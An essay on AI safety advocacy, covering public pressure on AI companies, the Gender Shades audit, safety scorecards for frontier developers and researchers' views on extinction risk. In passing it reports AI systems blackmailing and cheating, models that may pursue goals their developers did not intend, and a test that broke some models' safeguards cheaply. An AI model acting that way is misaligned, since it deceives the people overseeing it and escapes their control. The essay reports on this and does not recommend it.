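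The campaigners criticized the developers by quoting their own fears about AI. They sent a truck around London's Parliament Square playing a video of Altman saying that the bad outcome of AGI was "lights out for all of us". The screen also showed Paul Christiano, who ran the Alignment Research Center, giving his estimate of the chance of doom. The back of the truck carried the words "Responsible Scaling: No checks, No limits, No control". Anthropic was most directly at issue, because the campaigners also used Amodei's statements about extinction to attack the kind of policy his company had just adopted.

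Tyler Johnston, who had worked on campaigns for farm animals, argued in the EA Forum post *Being mindful of the incentives created by pressure campaigns* that campaigners should not attack AI companies for admitting the danger or publishing inadequate safety policies. Johnston thought that legislators and the public take the danger seriously when the head of an AI company admits it, and that an inadequate policy is better than none. If campaigners turn the admission into a soundbite and the policy into a scandal, the next executive will say less, and the next company will publish nothing. Public anger would also fall on people who admit the risk rather than those who deny it.

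He compared this with how animal welfare groups treat restaurants. When the fried chicken chain Popeyes promised to improve the lives of its chickens, Mercy for Animals publicly commended it. Johnston doubted that anyone at the group thought Popeyes had stopped mistreating animals. The praise showed Popeyes' competitors that moving first would bring some relief.

One commenter disagreed. Like Elmore, he thought extreme activists help moderate ones, and he put the risk of AI executives going silent close to zero. Johnston answered that radicals can help when they attack a whole industry, but attacking a reform is different. While he was campaigning to get hens out of cages, some activists called cage-free eggs a scam. In his experience, this only spread the belief that the reform was meaningless, even though evidence showed it cut the hens' hours of suffering by nearly half. The commenter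 changed his mind about that case and retracted his comment.

Campaigners can also discourage executives from speaking candidly by quoting them inaccurately. *Taking control* (2023), a paper on policies against extinction risk, attributes to Amodei an estimate of around 10–25% for a "civilization-scale catastrophe". Control AI, in its account of its campaign, writes that the major AI labs admit that AGI has "a 10-25% chance of wiping out humanity". If this is the same estimate, Control AI has attributed Amodei's figure to all the major labs and changed the outcome from catastrophe to extinction. An executive who saw that happen would have a good reason to stop giving estimates.

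The reply is that alarming beliefs deserve public pushback. If somebody thinks his product may well kill everyone, outsiders will ask why he is making it, but only if they know what he believes. One LessWrong commenter said it wasn't the public's job to arrange incentives so that executives tell the truth about the risk they impose on the world. The commenter argued that executives should tell the truth whatever the consequences, and that those who keep quiet are deceiving people. A former Google engineer countered with a motto from his old job, "hope is not a strategy". He has a point, since an executive's duty to speak doesn't make him more likely to do it. But Johnston also wanted the public to know what the executives believe, so the dispute is about whether people who quote them should also punish them for an incomplete reform.

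Events since then suggest that openness can survive punishment. Amodei kept speaking publicly about AI risk, putting the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25% in 2025. By November 2026, Anthropic was warning investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. That month, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cited both statements in a lawsuit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX on behalf of Public Citizen and three other organizations. Much of the case rests on the companies' own statements. The only one cited from Meta is a much milder statement by Zuckerberg about "safety concerns" and keeping control of superintelligence, so saying less did not protect Meta from this lawsuit.

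Executives have commercial reasons to say less even if no campaigner quotes them. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, pointed out that airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their advertisements because it makes passengers think of crashes. Amodei denied that warnings from AI executives had turned the public against the industry, and blamed its failure so far to deliver enough of its promised benefits. Coxon complained that many executives and senior researchers choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press and express fear in private, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. This fits Johnston's prediction, but ordinary public relations could also explain it, and nobody has separated the two explanations.

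After Coxon resigned, people used the same candid statements in very different ways. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Senator Bernie Sanders, promising a bill to pause AI development, noted that "the very people building this technology admit" the danger, according to Fortune (2026). Johnston hoped openness would have this effect. The computer scientist Cal Newport, who doesn't believe that AI agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, was furious. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he called a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products "a good start". Hubinger hadn't threatened anybody, and a researcher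 at another company who read that headline might well decide to keep his own estimate private.

### What insiders could lose

Alexander's other reason for not turning against the companies was that they had been generous. Many paid for safety teams and gave them access to the newest models, and some were willing to discuss shared rules on publishing dangerous results. Most AI researchers were neutral or mildly friendly towards safety work. He thought they might come to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists if the advocates declared war on AI companies.

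Grace disagreed that asking for caution betrays a friendship. Many AI researchers think the danger is serious and presumably don't want to destroy the world, so someone who asks them to slow down may be on their side. She agreed that companies might retaliate, but thought people should then say "we might get punished" instead of calling themselves disloyal. She also noted that the argument applies only to people who have access to lose. A journalist or a trade union can name a company without harming safety researchers' friendships, provided the company can distinguish the critics from the researchers.

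In 2025, two LessWrong members asked people who work at AI companies but would prefer a ban on AGI to say so publicly. They also asked everyone else to praise those who did and to be deeply skeptical of the motives of those who joined a company and kept quiet. One of them described conversations with friends who feared losing face with colleagues, or even losing their jobs.

Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, refused. He didn't think a ban was politically achievable, and he expected a public statement to either go unnoticed or annoy people inside the company. He doubted that anyone would get fired, since that would create a martyr. He was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers in general as "radical troublemakers" and stop listening to them, which he said had surely happened to some extent already. He thought an employee who wants to change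 opinion inside a company would do better to circulate a good memo.

Soares, who took the other side, agreed that an honest attempt to change minds internally might be even better for a little-known researcher. But he thought politicians notice what AI company employees leave out. Employees who say that AI is risky could be asking for a bigger safety budget, whereas "please shut everyone down including me" is much harder to misunderstand. He guessed that even twelve respected people at one company could change what their colleagues felt able to say. If a company barred its researchers from talking to the press because they had mentioned in passing that the race was crazy, he would suspect it of using them to make the work look responsible.

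How much insiders lose by speaking out is unclear. A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind recalled a vague fear of talking publicly, but in hindsight could often find nothing concrete behind it. In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more powerful called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless" and said that people could express such views inside the company without much penalty. The employee didn't expect other companies to be as tolerant. These accounts describe what happens when insiders speak for themselves. They offer little evidence on whether insiders also lose influence when an outsider condemns their employer.

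Advisers to governments have a similar worry. A co-founder of CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2026 that he used to arrive at meetings with urgent talking points and go through all of them, an approach he called "the bazooka". A campaigner can do this with members of parliament because there are hundreds of them, but in the executive branch perhaps three or four people matter for AI policy, and they all know each other. He now tries to be useful first. He listens, sends a short note on whatever the official is working on, and waits until the official trusts him enough to call with a question about the dangers. He added that an adviser must eventually say what he believes or become a sycophant.

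He could point to some results, such as the questions CeSIA helped add to the reporting form that the G7's Hiroshima AI Process sends to AI companies, including one on protecting whistleblowers. But he estimated that about 70% of CeSIA's work consists of private memos and letters, each written for a single policymaker and seen by nobody else. He had opened with a long list of achievements in AI governance, which he credited to private influence in general. After a reader who works in the same French circles doubted CeSIA's part in them, he added a note saying that CeSIA had not been in the room for the vast majority. He also conceded that public pressure may have given the insiders their access. To assure officials that a proposal is politically safe, his own organization uses an opinion poll in which French people favored limits on AI by nine to one.

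The same reader's more damaging point was that private work has no way of correcting itself. If an adviser gives bad advice, nobody criticizes it in public and his reputation doesn't suffer, yet he may use up an official's patience with every other group that cares about AI safety. Counting successes doesn't solve this. The co-founder measures his work partly by how often official documents cite CeSIA's recommendations. A critic at Control AI answered that officials cite only language they already find acceptable, so a high count may show that the adviser has adapted to the government. Alexander had encountered the same lack of clarity in 2022, when he asked people in AI policy what the plan was. They told him that somebody else was probably working on it, or that maybe it was a secret.

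Public campaigners exaggerate their influence too. Control AI takes credit for the Bletchley summit's communiqué not endorsing scaling policies, though no one can be sure that governments would have endorsed them otherwise. But the group had said publicly what it wanted, so anyone can check the communiqué against its demands. Outsiders usually can't tell even what an adviser asked for in a private memo.

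## The case for comparing all developers by one published standard

Outsiders can't easily check what a private adviser asks for, and a company that is singled out can always ask why its critics didn't choose a competitor. People who favor a common standard hope to avoid both problems by naming every developer, measuring them all the same way, and publishing the method with the results. In the version with the best evidence, they also warn the companies in advance and choose a defect that the companies can fix.

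That evidence comes from software that analyzes faces and has nothing to do with extinction. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) studied how three companies responded after researchers published their products' error rates. They argue that many audits of commercial software put less pressure on companies than they could. Some auditors leave out the companies' names, so the public doesn't know which ones to pressure. Others name a single company, so its rivals have no reason to react. If auditors name several competitors together, each company knows that the others have seen the same results, and the first to improve makes the rest look worse.

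Scott Alexander worried that shaming would slow down careful companies and let careless ones overtake them. Comparing all developers by one published standard is supposed to make competition favor careful companies instead, because a company falls behind by leaving a defect unfixed. The argument depends heavily on whether that remains true when the defect is expensive to fix.

### The Gender Shades audit

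In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three products that guess whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, made by IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose product is Face++. Their audit, Gender Shades, used photographs of members of parliament, of whom about 45% were women and 46% had darker skin. In some standard test sets, as few as 5% of the faces were darker-skinned. Buolamwini and Gebru counted errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men. All three products did worst on darker-skinned women. IBM's got about 35% of them wrong, while random guessing would get 50% wrong.

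The auditors followed a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a flaw usually tells the manufacturer before publishing it. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a copy of the paper that left out the companies' names, and told them when it would come out. On 9 February 2018 the New York Times reported the results and named the companies. Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference on 24 February.

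Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on 21 August 2018. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, a small face recognition company, neither of which had been in the first audit.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
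| Microsoft | yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | no | not measured | 8.7% | not measured | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | no | not measured | 6.6% | not measured | 22.5 points |

The gap is close to the error rate on darker-skinned women because the products made almost no mistakes on their best group. The named companies' error rates on darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 (IBM) to 30.4 (Face++) percentage points. Amazon still misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.50%, though neither made any mistakes on lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft referred to Gender Shades when they released their new versions, which is better evidence of a connection between the paper and the improvements than the timing alone.

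### How much of the improvement came from naming

The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks in the table. Nobody had tested their products in 2017, so Amazon could have improved by 20 points since then or not at all. Raji and Buolamwini concede that they can't draw conclusions about how fast the unnamed companies improved. They also picked Amazon because of news that it was promoting face recognition to the police, and Kairos because it had publicly responded to Gender Shades. Kairos's founder said that he cared about the problem personally, and the American Civil Liberties Union had separately audited Amazon's product and criticized the company. Both companies had therefore heard the complaint, even though they hadn't appeared in this particular comparison.

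All three named companies improved greatly, while both unnamed ones performed about as badly as the named ones had fifteen months earlier. This is the result to expect if naming worked, but with only five companies, it could also be due to luck or to a difference between the companies unrelated to the audit. Research on press releases about workplace safety violations has much larger comparison groups. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own audit, although anyone who rebuilt the set of photographs could check the error rates.

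The private notice makes it harder to say what caused the change. Raji and Buolamwini report that IBM released its new version after 66 days, Microsoft after 189 and Face++ after 190. These counts make sense only if they start on 19 December, when the companies received the paper. That puts IBM's release on 23 February, the day before the conference, and Buolamwini presented IBM's updated results alongside her own when the study came out. Counting from the newspaper article would put the release in mid-April, too late for her to present those results.

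So IBM must have done most of the work before any newspaper named it. Microsoft and Face++ released theirs in late June, more than four months after the article. The private letter may have been enough to move IBM, or IBM may have hurried because it knew the publication date and wanted good news to announce. No company received only the private warning or only the publicity, so the study can't separate their effects. It supports the combination of a private warning, a deadline and then public naming.

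It is less clear whether the method would work on a defect that companies have reasons to keep. IBM, Microsoft and Kairos all emphasized better data, which suggests that the named companies fixed much of the problem by collecting more varied photographs. This made their products more accurate overall, and customers pay for accuracy. A frontier developer that agrees to delay a model loses customers and perhaps its lead, while most of the benefit goes to people who will never buy anything from it.

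Even the easy fix had limits, because improving a system's accuracy at guessing sex doesn't necessarily make it better at recognizing people. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later examined 189 face recognition algorithms. In tests of whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM also tried to address the bias by building a collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the subjects' consent.

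A more accurate product can also help the police track more people. In June 2020 IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon stopped selling its product to the police for at least a year, and Microsoft refused to sell to them until there was a federal law. Stopping sales is closer to what campaigners want from AI companies than improving accuracy is. But these decisions came more than two years after the audit, during nationwide protests for racial equality, and one of the three companies hadn't been in the audit. Civil rights groups and Amazon shareholders had cited the audit in letters, so it probably helped, though nobody can say how much.

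### Grading the frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, publishes the best-known scorecard of frontier developers, the *AI Safety Index* (2026). The latest edition, the fourth, came out in July 2026 and covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains, which range from testing for dangerous capabilities to protecting whistleblowers. The institute's staff collect public evidence and survey each company. Seven outside experts then give letter grades in the domains they know, using fixed standards and deciding for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute averages their grades within each domain and then averages the six domains. An A is worth 4.0, a C 2.0 and an F 0.

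| Company | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Existential Safety domain | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | D+ | yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | D | yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | F | yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | F | yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | F | no |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | F | no |
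| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | no |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 | F | no |

The institute wants these grades to do what Gender Shades did. Its two-page summary of the *AI Safety Index* describes the aim as "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards", though the institute's president, Max Tegmark, said when the first edition came out in 2024 that the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. That edition graded six companies. Anthropic came first with a C, Meta failed, and the other four got a D+ or lower.

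Anthropic has since gone up to a C+ and stayed there, but the grades aren't easy to compare over time. The institute has added companies and indicators, and one reviewer was new in 2026. Two of the new indicators cover military work and major safety incidents, so a company could lose marks in 2026 for something the institute didn't count in 2025. Small differences can also change a letter. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, when a C+ starts at 2.3. (The institute's own report still calls it a C+ in one place.)

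The larger moves are more informative. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after it ran more tests and published a fuller safety framework, a document that sets out how a company will find and control severe risks. xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Reviewers cited reports that people had used its Grok model to create sexual images of minors, as well as its weak testing. xAI also failed to answer the survey for the first time since the index began, so missing information may explain some of its fall.

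SaferAI, a nonprofit that specializes in risk management, rates only the safety frameworks. It began rating them in October 2024 and last updated its ratings in July 2026. Its most detailed account is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scores twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. For each of the 780 scores, the paper quotes the relevant passage, explains the reasoning and suggests an improvement. Companies therefore learn exactly what to fix, as they did from Gender Shades.

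They also calculated that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median, if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve had made on each criterion. This is a good reply to a company that calls a safety measure impractical, because a competitor has already promised to do it. It also shows how far rivalry alone could raise standards. On governance, which includes audits and who can veto a release, the best existing commitments would score 75% and the median company scores 20%, so companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors. On deciding how much risk is acceptable and when to act, the best commitments would score only 28%. A company could match all of them and still be far below what SaferAI would expect of a nuclear plant.

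Other trackers record what companies have promised and what they do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research nonprofit that proposed such policies in 2023, compares twelve companies' frameworks, including the conditions under which each company says it would halt development, but does not grade them. The researcher Zach Stein-Perlman built a tracker of companies' safety claims and a separate scorecard, AI Lab Watch (2025). The scorecard gives the most weight to risk assessment (27% of the score) and to preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers (21%). In July 2025, Anthropic scored 27%, DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%.

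The scorecards mostly disagree below first place. That same month SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22% and DeepMind 20%, so DeepMind came fourth on its list but second on AI Lab Watch's. This is partly because AI Lab Watch gives companies credit for publishing safety research, where DeepMind does well, while SaferAI looks only at their written frameworks. A company with a poor grade can choose the scorecard that suits it, which weakens the pressure that a single standard was supposed to create.

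### Whether companies have responded

Tegmark thinks that companies improve over time, and gave the example of Google becoming more open about its whistleblower policy (Kulp, 2025, *It's 'kind of jarring'*). He may be right, but he is the grader, and Google may have had other reasons. The best-documented reply from a graded company is a complaint from DeepMind, which had twice Meta's score in SaferAI's first ratings but had fallen behind Meta by July 2025. DeepMind said the report left out some of its safety work, according to Semafor. IBM and Microsoft publicly credited Gender Shades for changes in their conduct, but no frontier developer seems to have done the same for a grade.

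The most burdensome promise the companies made was to pause if their models came too close to certain dangers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all pledged this in some form, but the Future of Life Institute reported that all four had weakened or dropped the pledge by July 2026, and that some had made a pause depend on what their competitors did. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but Anthropic kept its C+ grade and its first place.

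This is poor evidence that grades change expensive decisions. It also shows that competition can undermine safety. Face analysis companies had a reason to match the most accurate product, whereas developers with pause pledges can point to their least cautious competitor and ask for the same freedom. The developers might have retreated even further without the grades, but there is no ungraded group of frontier developers to compare them with.

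The graders did at least notice the retreat, because the companies had published their promises and reviewers could compare the old versions with the new ones. It made the headline of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Legislators can use that record even if the companies ignore it. California's SB 53 already lets the state fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. Under a law like that, a company that writes down a specific promise because of a scorecard can't quietly take it back, although it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

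### How a company can raise its grade without lowering risk

Half of the ten indicators in the index's Information Sharing domain concern reports, pledges and statements that a company can submit or sign. They cover reporting to the G7, signing a European code of practice, joining the safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, answering the institute's survey and endorsing the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. If a company with xAI's grades did all of this and moved from a D to a B in that domain, it would gain two points in one of the six domains. Its overall score would rise from 0.65 to 0.98 and its grade from an F to a D-, even if it trained and tested its models exactly as before. Reviewers can give signatures little weight, so this improvement isn't guaranteed. But in the Safety Frameworks domain, they gave a little credit to some companies with no safety framework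 for having signed commitments that one reviewer called "generic".

Two of those five indicators reward cooperation with the institute itself, because the survey and the call to prohibit superintelligence were both its own projects. The institute also campaigns for AI regulation. Raji and Buolamwini wanted an auditor to be a neutral third party, like the accountants who check a company's books. A company that dislikes its grade can fairly object that the institute is an opponent as well as a judge. The outside panel assigns the grades, which partly answers this objection, but the institute chooses the indicators and the reviewers.

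The averaging can also hide the danger that worries people most. The Existential Safety domain, which covers whether a company could control AI as capable as people or more so, counts for one sixth of the total. If Anthropic's D+ there became a zero, its overall score would fall by about 0.22, to 2.44, which would still be a C+ and still rank first. Several reviewers described Anthropic and OpenAI as "racing towards recursive self-improvement". But none of the 37 indicators measures how fast a company is making its models more powerful, so a developer could double its speed and keep its grade.

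SaferAI's ratings don't have that problem, but they reward companies for what they write. Stelling and colleagues say they assess whether a commitment is present, which tells you little about its quality or whether the company keeps it. A company could quickly score 51% by copying the best sentence from each competitor. Most existing frameworks already leave room to back out, using phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like a pause. Fines for broken promises could make this worse, because they would make vague promises safer to publish than precise ones.

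Performance tests are harder to satisfy with paperwork, but companies can still choose a flattering way to take them. IBM reported that its new product misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women on its own version of the Gender Shades test. Raji and Buolamwini, who counted every answer, measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99% confident. Outsiders knew about the difference because they had run the test themselves.

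The opposite problem, which gets less attention, is that a company can lower risk in ways that no scorecard picks up. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it, and that it may undervalue a good safety culture. It also has to assume that official reports are true. These limits give managers who want a better grade a reason to spend money on measures the institute can see.

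### Testing the models themselves

Some newer scorecards are closer to Gender Shades because they measure what a product does. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried to break the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Google DeepMind's C in the institute's index that month had not indicated that one of its models would do about as badly as xAI's.

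FAR.AI also published a minimum standard containing only defenses that at least one developer already uses. Google and xAI can't easily say that these defenses are impossible, and they could adopt them without stopping any development. Missing defenses look like the sort of defect on which public comparison has worked before. But the standard covers only part of the risk, because a model that refuses to help a terrorist may still pursue goals its developers didn't intend.

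Companies whose models anyone can download are a harder case. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that such models did worst in a December comparison of how AI systems behave when they act on their own. A bad result might lead the developer to release a safer model next time, but the developer can't recall the copies people already have. And if customers choose these models because they are cheap and easy to modify, a poor safety score may not reduce sales much.

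Nobody has yet repeated the 2018 experiment on frontier models. FAR.AI could do so by retesting the same four developers after they have had time to respond. It would learn more if it also tested several other developers now and kept those results private until the second round. That would give it earlier figures for the comparison group, which Raji and Buolamwini did not have for Amazon and Kairos. But FAR.AI would stay silent in public for months about any weak safeguards it found, so it would at least have to warn those developers privately. That would again make it hard to tell the warning's effect from that of publication.

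## How AI researchers respond to "don't build Skynet"

Unlike a company whose safeguards fail a test, which knows what to repair, a researcher who hears "don't build Skynet" can comply only by giving up the work, so the message has to be unusually convincing. It combines an image from a film, a claim that AI could kill everyone, and an accusation that the listener is helping to bring this about. A researcher can find the film silly and still fear extinction, or agree that AGI might cause extinction but deny that their own project will, yet people often argue about all three parts as if they were one. By 2011 some researchers were complaining that such talk cost them funding, but that doesn't show whether it ever changed their minds.

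### A researcher who stood accused

Ben Goertzel has spent decades trying to build AGI. In 2010 he wrote a blog post about OpenCog, the open-source system he was working on, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute filled the comments with hopes that it would fail before it killed everybody. One wrote that anyone who goes ahead without being 100% sure that an AGI is safe is "committing the Holocaust". Others sent him similar messages by email.

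He answered in an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He used the name "Scary Idea" for the belief that anyone who builds advanced AGI without something like a proof of its safety will very probably end the human race. He couldn't find a clear argument for this belief, so he put one together himself, in four steps. First, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Second, human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon drift into having little respect for us. Third, past a certain level, an AGI is likely to improve itself so fast that nobody can stop it. Fourth, unless it started from a provably safe design, it would then probably not respect people's right to exist.

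Goertzel found the first step plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values had changed a great deal over time and survived, and that progress towards the dangerous level would be fairly gradual. He also doubted that anyone could prove a practical AGI safe. He wanted to build simple AGIs first, such as robot maids and video game characters, study how they behave, and then let humanity decide whether to go further. As for the Holocaust, he suggested, mostly as a joke, that people who avoid building AGI are "killing my grandma", since AGI could cure diseases.

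So he accepted that AGI might, in the worst case, wipe out humanity, but rejected both the claim that this was likely and the accusation. The comments certainly reached him, as people who favor naming would predict, but he kept building.

Goertzel had already heard the argument privately from people he got on with, and their friendly persuasion worked no better than the commenters' rude public accusations, which came from strangers. In *Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, his 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he recalls that Yudkowsky visited his company in New York in 2000 to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. The Singularity Institute later helped pay for OpenCog and gave Goertzel the title of Director of Research. By his own account, he reached largely the same conclusion in 2025 as in 2010, and he is now building another AGI system, Hyperon.

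Other accused developers have responded similarly. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate people's work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they write, "Our critics tell us that our work will destroy the world." They object more to the lack of evidence than to the tone. They think that Yudkowsky and Soares's book relies on parables, and that the bad behavior it lists from existing AI systems, such as blackmail and cheating, looks human rather than alien. They expect developers to make AI safe the way engineers made cars and planes safe, by fixing the problems in one version after another.

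Barnett and colleagues, like Goertzel, reject Yudkowsky's premise that developers would get no second attempt. Someone who expects warning signs along the way has a reason to keep building and watch for them, and phrasing the accusation more kindly does not weaken that reason. People who build AI for a living also have a motive to find the argument weak, but their motive is not evidence that the argument is strong.

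### A letter that accused nobody

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter with a very different message. More than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers signed it at the start, including both founders of Vicarious and all three founders of DeepMind, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), says AI might help end disease and poverty, mentions "potential pitfalls", and recommends more research because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It doesn't mention killer robots or extinction, name a culprit, or ask anyone to stop. More than 11,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk, Yann LeCun, Jen-Hsun Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Yudkowsky, Soares and Goertzel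 himself.

A signature on such a mild letter shows little about what the signer believed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, signed it. David Krueger, then a master's student in his group, remembers Bengio saying around that time that the worries in the press came from people reading "too much science fiction". He also remembers Bengio sending the group's mailing list an article that criticized the letter. Krueger, by contrast, wrote to the same list that the research plan attached to the letter lacked urgency, and guessed that this was deliberate, to win wider support.

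Kumar (2015) reports in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that Elon Musk said he gave $10 million because so many leading researchers had called AI safety important. Open Philanthropy recommended another $1,186,000. In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute awarded about $7 million to 37 teams chosen from nearly 300 applicants. Teams at Berkeley and Oxford would study how AI could learn people's preferences by watching them. A researcher at MIRI would work on keeping a superintelligent system's interests in line with human values. Oxford and Cambridge shared £1 million for policy and technical research, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

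This was a real gain for a new field, though the teams received an average of only about $190,000 each for up to three years. By then, Vicarious alone had raised ten times as much as all 37 teams received together.

The organizers also tried to keep the film out of the discussion. Max Tegmark said that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was "that it distracts from the real issues". But a day after the announcement, Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) said the money was meant to keep AIs from "going down Skynet's path". Journalists may well make the comparison even when speakers avoid it.

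Several signers went on to build the systems that others on the list feared. Demis Hassabis still leads DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Ilya Sutskever, then at Google, helped Musk and others found OpenAI that December, and Musk later started xAI. Huang's company sells many of the chips AI developers use. Signing the letter didn't commit them to slowing down, so none of them broke a promise. The letter made safety research respectable and raised money for it without requiring signers to change their own work.

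### What researchers say they fear

In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's group, half of the researchers who answered put the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5% or more. This is the best-known figure for researchers' fear of extinction. Of the roughly 20,000 people invited, 2,778 responded.

Some researchers objected to the survey's questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the survey and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and that some told respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it because the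 survey didn't specify how AI would kill everybody. Others distrusted AI Impacts because some of its money came from effective altruist funders. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether researchers see extinction as a real concern.

Dietterich had signed the 2015 letter and won one of its grants, so he wasn't simply hostile to AI safety. He was willing to work on AI that behaves cautiously in situations its designers never imagined, but he thought the survey's respondents should have been asked for a careful analysis of the risks instead of how much to worry. The claim of extinction was an obstacle, at least for him, even though nobody had mentioned a film or accused him of anything.

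When AI researchers describe their main worry about AI in their own words, few name existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted papers in AI and related fields. They analyzed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024, about 4% of the people invited. The question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" drew 3,718 answers. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation, 7.1% for jobs and 5.1% for hype. One respondent dismissed a "SkyNet-like scenario" and was instead afraid of people using much stupider AI for their own benefit.

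O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks, but their question can't support that much. Someone who sees a 5% chance of extinction may still worry most about misuse, which is already happening, so the results of the two surveys could both be true of the same person. The figure also depends on how the team sorted the answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, notes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI. Adding the answers about control, superintelligence, loss of human agency and unspecified dangers raises the share to at most 12%, which is still a small minority. But 77% of the sample worked in universities and research organizations, so the survey is a poor guide to the views of staff at frontier developers, and AI has become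 far more capable since it was conducted.

About half of the researchers thought AGI was inevitable. Of those who didn't, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who did. To researchers who don't think AGI is inevitable, a warning that it will kill everyone may sound like advertising for the companies that promise to build it.

Surprisingly, two thirds of the same researchers agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' effects in the real world. Agreeing that creators in general are responsible is easier than accepting blame yourself. Still, a critic who names a developer for harm that has already happened probably starts with more agreement from researchers than one who names a developer for risking the end of the world.

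### Annoyance and persuasion

In 2022, Vael Gates and Collin Burns tested which explanations of AI risk appealed to AI researchers. They showed eight texts and talks to 28 researchers, chosen at random from those with papers at three leading machine learning conferences, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 how much they liked and agreed with each one. They also asked how informative each one was. Gates reports that a series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, ranked first. A talk on existential risk by Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whom Elmore later called a sellout, ranked last. Participants disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fears, and wanted experimental evidence and the views of AI researchers.

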